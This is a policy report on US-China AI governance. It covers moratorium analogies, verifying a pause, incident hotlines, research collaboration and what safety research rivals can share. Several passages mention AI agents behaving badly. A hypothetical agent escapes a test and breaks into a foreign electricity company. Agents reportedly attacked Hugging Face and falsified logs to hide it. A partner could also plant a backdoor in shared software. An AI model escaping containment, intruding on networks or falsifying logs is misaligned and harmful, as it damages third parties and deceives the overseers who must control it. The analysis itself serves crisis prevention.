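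Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, yet Berg later wrote that scientists had observed it universally. They had several reasons to comply. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew each other. Many of the laboratories relied on the same public agencies for funding. A scientist who broke the moratorium would gain little without publishing, and publication would reveal the violation. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, and everyone knew it would soon be reconsidered at a meeting.

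Little money was at stake either, since the first big company in the field, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. A fairly modest commercial race strained the rules in 1977, when several groups were competing to clone the gene for insulin and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, but the journal *Science* found out and reported the breach.

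Military rivalry played little part in the moratorium on recombinant DNA research because the scientists were worried about accidents in their own laboratories, and the organisers deliberately kept biological warfare off the agenda. The United States had abandoned biological weapons, and the convention banning them was about to take effect, so Western scientists had little reason to think that a delay would help an enemy. But Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, had already helped persuade his government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and the state agency Biopreparat was secretly working on them. The moratorium held among scientists who published their work, but that is not evidence that a military programme would have observed it.

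### How well each comparison fits AI

A past agreement is a good guide to an AI pause if the activity it restricted was similar to AI development in visibility, number of actors, speed of change and value to civilians.

| Activity | How visible it was | Who had to comply | Speed of change | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | High, except for small underground tests | Three states at first | Moderate | Almost none |
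| Battleships | High | Five navies | Slow, with years to build each ship | Almost none |
| Biological weapons | Very low | Any state with good laboratories | Slow, then faster with genetic engineering | High for the underlying research |
| Strategic missiles | High for silos, low for mobile launchers | Two states | Slow | Low |
| Recombinant DNA | High among scientists who published, low otherwise | A small group of laboratories | Fast | High, but mostly in the future |
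| Frontier AI | High for large data centres, low for their workloads and for research | Two main states and about ten companies | Very fast | High already |

No case matches AI on all four tests. The small number of main actors makes a pause easier, and large data centres are nearly as hard to hide as battleships. But companies have built frontier data centres in as little as four months, while a battleship took years, so a government would have less time to respond. AI differs even more from battleships and missiles in its civilian value. Millions of people and businesses would notice limits on AI, whereas nobody lost useful services when the navies stopped building battleships.

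The closest match for AI computing may be the aircraft industry between the wars, which governments tried and failed to limit. Like AI computing, it changed fast, and the same factories served airlines and air forces. Coe and Vaynman consider a drastic alternative for land forces, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could then have checked compliance without inspectors, since any vehicle factory would have been a violation, but civilians would have had to give up cars and lorries. Similarly, a ban on new AI chips would be easier to check than a limit on how companies use them, because any production would be a violation, but it would also deprive civilians of new chips.

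If governments won't go that far, controls on nuclear materials suggest where to put a limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that plants for making bomb fuel are usually large, few and slow, while turning the fuel into a bomb is a small job that could be done at any of many military bases. Inspecting the fuel plants is therefore safer and easier. The AI equivalents of these plants are chip factories and large data centres. Algorithms would be much harder to inspect, because they resemble the bomb-making stage and, in the worst case, the biological research that the Soviet Union concealed.

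Civilian ownership could even help, because inspections threaten a country's security less if the sites belong to companies and contain few military secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on this. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Governments could try a similar division between commercial and military data centres, but it would be harder to sustain for AI. A commercial data centre can hold the weights of a model that an army also wants, and a military data centre outside the inspections could carry out an entire forbidden training run by itself.

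## How can an accident or a suspicion be kept from becoming a crisis?

Two governments can stop an accident or a suspicion from becoming a crisis if they can ask each other about it quickly and get an answer that is hard to fake. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. By late November, they had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer.

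### Why a pause raises the stakes

During a pause, a new and unexplained data centre in Inner Mongolia could be the first sign of a breakout, though it would be unremarkable in ordinary competition. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network also becomes more alarming, because if it is more skilled than any model its country has declared, it may be evidence of secret training. A leaked claim about a hidden project could come from a real informant, an angry former employee or a third country that wants the pause to fail.

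Suppose American intelligence thinks there is a 5% chance that China has a secret project. Satellites then find a building that they would have an 80% chance of seeing if the project existed and a 10% chance of seeing anyway. The chance that the project exists rises to:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A second, unrelated event that looked equally suspicious would raise the probability to 77%. In the earlier example with high shared danger, the United States does better by racing once it thinks China is more likely than not to be racing. Two innocent events could therefore end a pause that both countries had kept.

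A visit by inspectors would help, but a Chinese denial wouldn't, because an honest government and a cheating one would both deny it. If an innocent site had a 90% chance of satisfying inspectors and a secret project only 20%, a satisfactory visit after the first event would lower the estimated chance of a secret project from 30% to 9%.

Delay also does harm, especially late in a pause, when the response window has shrunk. In Gan's main example, three months of unanswered questions would use up a quarter of the window at the start of the pause but more than half of it after two years.

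### One intrusion, without a channel and with one

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Here is one. A year into a joint pause, an AI agent escapes a test at an American company and breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company.

Chinese engineers notice on the first night. They see coordinated connections from American servers but can't tell whether a spy agency, a criminal or a runaway program is behind them. The American company may not know either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026), that attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

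Without a channel, Chinese diplomats call their usual contacts in Washington, who know nothing about the intrusion and say so. This sounds like a lie to Beijing. By the third day, the electricity company has disconnected part of its network and the Chinese military has put its own hackers on alert. American intelligence detects the alert but not the reason for it, and some officials suspect that China is about to break out of the pause. China then stops admitting inspectors because it thinks the inspectors' government is attacking it. Washington has to decide whether to restart AI development without yet knowing that an American company caused the trouble.

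If there is a channel, a Chinese duty officer sends an American counterpart the times and source addresses of the connections and asks whether they came from an American system. The American officer acknowledges the message and asks companies to check which agents were running at those times. Washington says when it will shut off the suspected servers, and Chinese engineers see the intrusion stop at that time. This shows that Washington can control the problem and wants it to end, though it doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident, because a government can also stop its own attack. Inspectors can later check that the agent ran on a model the United States had declared.

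Officials could also pass on mistakes through the channel. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, so a company's first explanation may be wrong. An officer who says "we don't know yet" does less damage than one who gives a firm assurance and withdraws it two days later. A government that really was attacking could also use the channel to stall.

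Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline a step in the right direction. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his warning that it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Officials from the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries. The Americans came to discuss security risks and complained about China's misuse of AI. The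 Chinese saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, and complained about chip controls. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but it produced no joint statement or project.

They later agreed to a second round, which never happened. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue. After Trump returned to office, Washington showed little interest, and contact on AI was mostly about chips. Officials also had no unfinished task from Geneva to give them a reason to meet again.

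The two countries did reach one understanding in the meantime. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the two leaders' first such statement, but it is narrow and doesn't obviously cover an AI system that interprets radar warnings or recommends a strike to a general.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry announced it on 19 May, before the White House formally did. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for September as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI.

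Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng settled the outline a few days before the presidents met in Washington that month. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and Bessent wanted protocols so that both governments could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents. The presidents then endorsed the dialogue and the line. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the Super Intelligence Dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and promises another exchange by November. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

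On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He adds in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that competition over AI would not affect this understanding. The understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military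 AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In an NBC interview, reported in the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, he acknowledged that he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

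It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. According to the Korea Times, the fact sheet probably referred to the presidents' own meeting, but Bessent had said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss protocols. Press accounts of the summit describe the presidents discussing AI, but mention no separate session of officials and no working incident line.

Within a week, attention had returned to trade. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing had just extended its suspension of the mineral export ban to 27 January, and the presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

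None of the 2026 agreements limits or slows AI development, for example by requiring either country to cancel a training run, use less compute or delay a model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He reasons that China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. He still values the talks as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other.

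### What the agreements leave undefined

Experts don't agree on what should count as an incident. At the September talks, the US proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests a lower threshold: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If the victim had been Chinese, the Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's.

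Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems. The Chinese security researcher Liu Chong has proposed that the two governments agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. The table shows one way to combine these ideas. Its reply times are invented.

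| Event | Who makes first contact | First reply due within |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign website and does little harm | Technical staff | One day |
| An AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Technical staff and senior officials | One hour |
| An AI incident affects nuclear command | The two leaders' offices | Minutes |
| A satellite finds an unexplained data centre, or someone alleges secret training | A joint commission | One week |

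The last row matters most for a pause, but none of the definitions above clearly covers it, because an unexplained building hasn't harmed anyone. Unless the governments widen the channel's purpose, an official who suspected a breakout would have no agreed way to ask about it.

The governments also have not said who would answer the line. Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Bessent and He, who negotiated the line, are economic officials, and their staff would not normally handle a cyberattack in the middle of the night. The person on duty would need the authority to question companies and reply without waiting for a minister. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies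 can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

Governments will also hesitate over what to disclose. A report of an intrusion shows the rival which attacks the victim can detect, and a report of an accident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A first message could cover only when the event began, which systems it affected, whether it is still going on and what the sender is doing to stop it, none of which requires disclosing model weights or intelligence methods.

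Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. A California law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is much too long for a hotline. Bessent wants AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. That would give them a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to delay reporting one while they consult lawyers. Lighter penalties for companies that report within hours would reduce that problem.

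### What the Cold War channels did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose a teleprinter because written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation errors less likely.

The best-known use of the Washington-Moscow hotline came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carrier aircraft took off to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the aircraft were about to join the war. A government that had to restart a large data centre for a harmless reason during a pause could likewise warn its rival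 before the rival detected the restart by satellite.

The US-Soviet hotline didn't oblige either side to use it. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The agreement defined what counted as an incident, which the United States and China have not yet done for AI.

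The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces. Their warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding, and their pilots flew low over the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep clear, banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and gave them signals for announcing their manoeuvres. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the agreement with making serious incidents less common. But it could not stop deliberate ones, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

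An AI version could require companies to test hacking agents only on isolated networks, and to label the agents so that a foreign engineer could tell whose they were. This would help with accidents like the one at the electricity company, but would do little about hidden training.

The closest model for handling suspicions of cheating is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to handle questions about their first strategic arms treaties. Its members met privately at least twice a year. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might hold forbidden missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch-control centres, and later intelligence convinced Washington that this was true. The Soviets complained that shelters the Americans had put over their own silos during construction blocked the view from satellites, and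 the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

An unexplained data centre is much like those silos. But the commission had written limits to apply, and each side could check the other's claims by satellite. The commission also failed when one side had really cheated. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk and called it a violation. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Six years was tolerable for an unfinished radar, but it is far longer than the response window in any of Gan's examples.

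### Calls that China did not answer

China has often refused to talk to the US military when a call was most urgent. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that it had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans used it.

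In August 2022, Beijing cancelled several kinds of military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. The two countries agreed to restore military communication that November.

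Analysts usually give two reasons for this. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the leadership decides on a position, which can take days. Beijing also wants American patrols near its coast to stop, so it dislikes a hotline that makes them safer. The second reason applies less to a runaway AI agent, which China would presumably want to stop as much as the United States would. It could apply to questions about a secret data centre, if Chinese officials thought the calls were a way of spying.

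Governments can address both problems. American and Soviet operators tested their link every hour with harmless text, so an unanswered message would have meant a fault or a decision not to reply, not that nobody was on duty. The United States and China could authorize their AI duty officers in advance to send basic facts. They could also agree in writing to keep the line open when one of them suspends military talks in protest, though only a real dispute would show whether Beijing would keep that promise.

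## How much do AI researchers in rival countries still work together?

AI researchers in the United States and China still write many papers together, but Chinese research has grown so quickly that Americans take part in a shrinking share of it. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found authors from both countries on 141 of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is 2.7%, down from 3.0% a year earlier, when 134 of 4,497 papers were joint.

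### What the counts show

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) is the most careful long-run measurement. It covers almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, taken from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Since 2008, researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries, and the number has risen steadily.

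To judge whether that number was large for countries of this size, they generated 500 random networks for each year. Each country kept roughly its real number of international co-authorships and partner countries, but chance decided who the partners were. They then calculated:

*z* = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

The score for collaboration between the United States and China was below zero and fell further between 2000 and 2021, which means their researchers worked together even less than the size of their research would predict. They also cited each other's work less than predicted, and that score fell too.

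Politics can explain only part of this gap, which began to widen in the 2000s, long before the US government started investigating scientists with Chinese ties. A similar gap grew between the most productive European Union countries, even though France and Germany, for example, are hardly rivals in the same sense. Another reason may be that big research countries attract many smaller partners.

Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both, so ideas can still pass between the two rivals through these countries.

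These data stop in 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million papers from 2000 to 2025 in another database, Web of Science. They found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and they call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 106,622 papers from 13 top conferences between 2000 and 2024. From 2020 to 2024, work between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration, more than any other pair. In machine learning, the subfield closest to frontier AI, it made up only about 8%. The share of machine learning co-author pairs that crossed a border fell to 5%, which they suspect is partly due to worsening relations between the United States and China.

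That drop may be partly an error in the data. The same analysis finds company authors on only 11% of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024, which is hard to believe because Google was among the biggest contributors to these conferences. The analysis took affiliations from OpenAlex, which has them for only about half of AI papers, according to Hung (2025) in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. If a paper's affiliations are missing, its foreign and company partners aren't counted.

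Small yearly changes are even less reliable. ETO, a research data project at Georgetown University, reported that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers rose about 3% in 2021. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported Stanford University's finding that the number fell that year, from above 10,000 to about 9,660. Stanford's report the following year gave a 2.1% increase for the same period.

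### How joint work can grow and shrink at the same time

An invented example shows how reports of growth and decline can both be right:

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI papers | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| American AI papers | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Joint papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of Chinese papers with an American author | 10% | 5% |
| Share of American papers with a Chinese author | 5% | 8% |
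| Joint papers that size would predict | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The last row shows the number of joint papers predicted by a simplified version of the random networks, which multiplies the two countries' total international co-authorships and divides by the world total. If the United States had 5,000 in the first year, China 3,000 and the world 15,000, the prediction would be 5,000 × 3,000 ÷ 15,000, or 1,000 joint papers. If the three totals grow to 9,000, 10,000 and 30,000, the prediction rises to 3,000. Joint papers have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, but they now reach only two-thirds of the prediction.

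Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined nearly 500,000 AI papers published up to 2021. A growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors slipped after 2017. According to Hung, China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. At the ICLR conference in 2026, institutions in mainland China appeared on 43.7% of accepted papers and American institutions on 31.9%, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*.

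The decline is clearer across technology research as a whole. In *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, Kan and Meghjani describe an Australian analysis of more than seven million papers in 74 fields. Americans took part in only a quarter of China's international collaborations, whereas a decade earlier they took part in more than half.

These trends have changed what each country would lose from a complete break. A break in 2000 would have cut Chinese researchers off from the world's leading AI scientists, while Americans would have lost little. Chinese researchers now have many more good partners at home, and an American who avoids Chinese partners gives up a much larger part of the field.

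### What joint papers achieve

AI papers with authors from both China and the United States tend to have more impact than similar papers that one country produced without the other. *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) found this by matching the two kinds of paper, using data on more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers.

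The difference in citations doesn't prove that working together made the research better. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and matching can't fully account for talent or for how promising an idea was at the start. A joint paper also has colleagues in two countries who are likely to notice and cite it, so it could collect more citations than an equally good paper from one country. A ban on joint work would probably prevent some good research, but we can't tell how much from the difference in citations.

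AlShebli and her colleagues also found that most AI scientists who move to China come from the United States, and most who move to the United States come from China. After moving, they often keep working with people in the country they left. Visa rules that keep students from going abroad can therefore reduce joint research years later, because those students don't form ties with researchers there.

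### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese positions or funding. Many of those cases were unsuccessful. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. He then moved from semiconductor research to another subject. The department ended the programme in February 2022 after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

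The best evidence of its wider effects comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They identified 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others.

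Many moved to new topics. They had no significant loss of federal funding relative to the comparison group, while those who stayed with their old topics lost more. But changing topics gave little protection to early-career researchers, scientists of Asian descent or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. Researchers also tend to get fewer citations for papers on topics that are new to them.

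The study covers all of science and engineering, not just AI, and it can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of other events after 2018, such as the pandemic, which probably disrupted work with China more than work with most other countries. Lower funding also doesn't prove that agencies discriminated, since some scientists stopped applying for grants. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the country.

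### Visas, data and travel

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions it believes support China's military. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk estimated in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021) that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. American agencies also require grant applicants to disclose foreign positions and funding, and a 2022 law bars the agencies from supporting members of foreign recruitment programmes that Congress considers harmful.

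China also has restrictions. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires an official review before anyone sends "important data" abroad, so a Chinese hospital may be unable to share patient scans with an American team training a model. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026, China reportedly barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

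Visas can be an obstacle even when neither country is the host. Chinese researchers submitted the most papers to the IJCAI conference in Bremen in August 2026, but visa problems kept many of them away, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

### The conference dispute of March 2026

American sanctions law also affects who may publish. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that the conference's foundation may not provide services, including peer review and editing, to anyone on a US list of "Specially Designated Nationals". This rule is not new, but on 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that linked to a much broader government sanctions database. The change seemed to bar researchers at Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and dozens of other Chinese organisations from submitting papers.

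Two days later, the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 27 March, the larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding trips to the conference and said it would no longer count papers accepted there in 2026 as representative work in its evaluations. NeurIPS corrected the link and apologised the same day, blaming "miscommunication" with its lawyers.

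Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* reports that the computer federation accepted this explanation but CAST kept its measures. Some Chinese scientists also turned down invitations to help run the review process, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Chinese researchers had good reason to stay worried even after the apology, because a mistake by one American foundation had briefly shut out some of China's main AI companies.

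NeurIPS kept some Chinese participation. Its December 2026 programme included a talk by Liu Tieyan, the first invited speaker from a university or institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

### Company laboratories

Liu had spent much of his career at Microsoft Research Asia, which shows how much an American company has contributed to Chinese AI. Microsoft opened the laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, four of its researchers introduced ResNet, a design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. Developers in the United States and elsewhere adopted it. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks the laboratory first among companies for papers written with universities and published at leading conferences, with 612 to Alibaba's 544.

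Laboratories like this also make joint research harder to count. A paper by Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua University has some authors employed by an American company, though all of them may work in Beijing. A database would then count the paper as Chinese if it goes by the authors' addresses, and as joint if it goes by the parent company.

American companies have since pulled back. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had restricted its Beijing laboratory's work on sensitive subjects such as quantum computing and facial recognition, and had opened another laboratory in Vancouver. IBM closed its main research operations in China later that year, and Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025.

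### Access to models

Researchers also need to use each other's models, if only to compare results. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024, and Anthropic refuses to serve companies that are majority Chinese-owned. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A rule based on nationality can also affect people who already work in the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. If a suspension based on nationality lasted, American laboratories would have to keep some of their best researchers away from their most capable systems.

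Open-weight models let researchers in rival countries build on each other's work without a shared project, visa or grant. An American student can download Alibaba's Qwen, examine how it works, train it further and publish the results without contacting anyone in China. Most of this exchange does not appear in co-authorship data. In WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS 2025, Qwen featured in 63 papers with American authors, and Meta's Llama models featured in 106 papers with Chinese authors.

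Publishing model weights is a limited substitute for working together. The weights show what a developer built, but not the failed experiments behind it or all the training data. The exchange has also become lopsided, because the leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret. Chinese researchers can't examine Claude's weights the way American researchers can examine Kimi K3's.

### What restrictions prevent and what they cost

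American officials can point to real harm. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while starting his own company in China. Others can also use open research for purposes its authors would reject. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had written papers with researchers at a Chinese military university, including work on analysing faces that critics feared could help with surveillance. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, identified about 8,800 papers that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of them involved people from China's defence research institutions.

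The committee's numbers measure exposure rather than damage, since anyone can read a published paper. But collaborators also learn things that are never published, such as which methods failed and how to get unreliable equipment to work. American taxpayers have good reason not to pay to train a rival's weapons scientists this way. Ding's crime is a weaker argument for limiting joint research, because he stole files as a Google employee. A ban on writing papers with Chinese universities would not have stopped him, though better security at Google might have.

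Restrictions can also push researchers to work for a rival country. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of being a communist. The United States held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

Newer evidence suggests the same kind of loss on a larger scale. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) estimates that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend American PhD programmes. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Chinese scientists also cited American research less, but this had no clear effect on their average productivity. Hostility towards China appeared to reduce the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists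 in the United States by 2–6%.

The United States therefore seems to have lost more than China from the early stage of this separation, at least in ordinary research output. These studies don't measure what the restrictions may have kept out of Chinese weapons or surveillance systems, so they can't show whether the loss was worthwhile. They suggest that screening for particular institutions and military projects would be better than treating every Chinese partner as a risk. China's measures also do harm. When CAST stopped paying for trips to NeurIPS, for example, the researchers hurt most were probably those without a rich company or university to send them.

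## Which research can rivals share without helping each other race?

Rivals can most safely share tools for checking that an agreement is being kept and common rules for handling danger, because neither reveals much about how to build a stronger model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reached this view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which sorts safety research by the risks of rivals doing it together.

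### The 2025 framework

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of joint research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help one country catch up with the other. It could expose secrets outside AI, such as a power grid's weak points when researchers study how a model might attack it. And it could give a hostile partner a way to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

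They rate each risk for four areas of research:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets exposed | Chance for a partner to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification tools | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
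| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard way to report accidents or to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. They are good candidates for sharing because they mostly record what specialists in both countries already know. Their weakness is that governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries.

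Verification tools are nearly as safe to share because they confirm a claim instead of uncovering something new. Any competitor would like to know what data a company used to train a model, but checking whether the company used one dataset that both sides have already named reveals much less. The remaining risks come from building the tools. Engineers may have to explain how their chips work, inspectors may see how a site is secured, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance.

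Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. Testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks takes expert knowledge of those subjects, and testers also have to learn how to get the best performance out of the model. For example, simply telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built this instruction into their products.

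Shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, is risky because it has so many uses. A partner could use chips meant for safety experiments to build something harmful, or could tamper with the chips.

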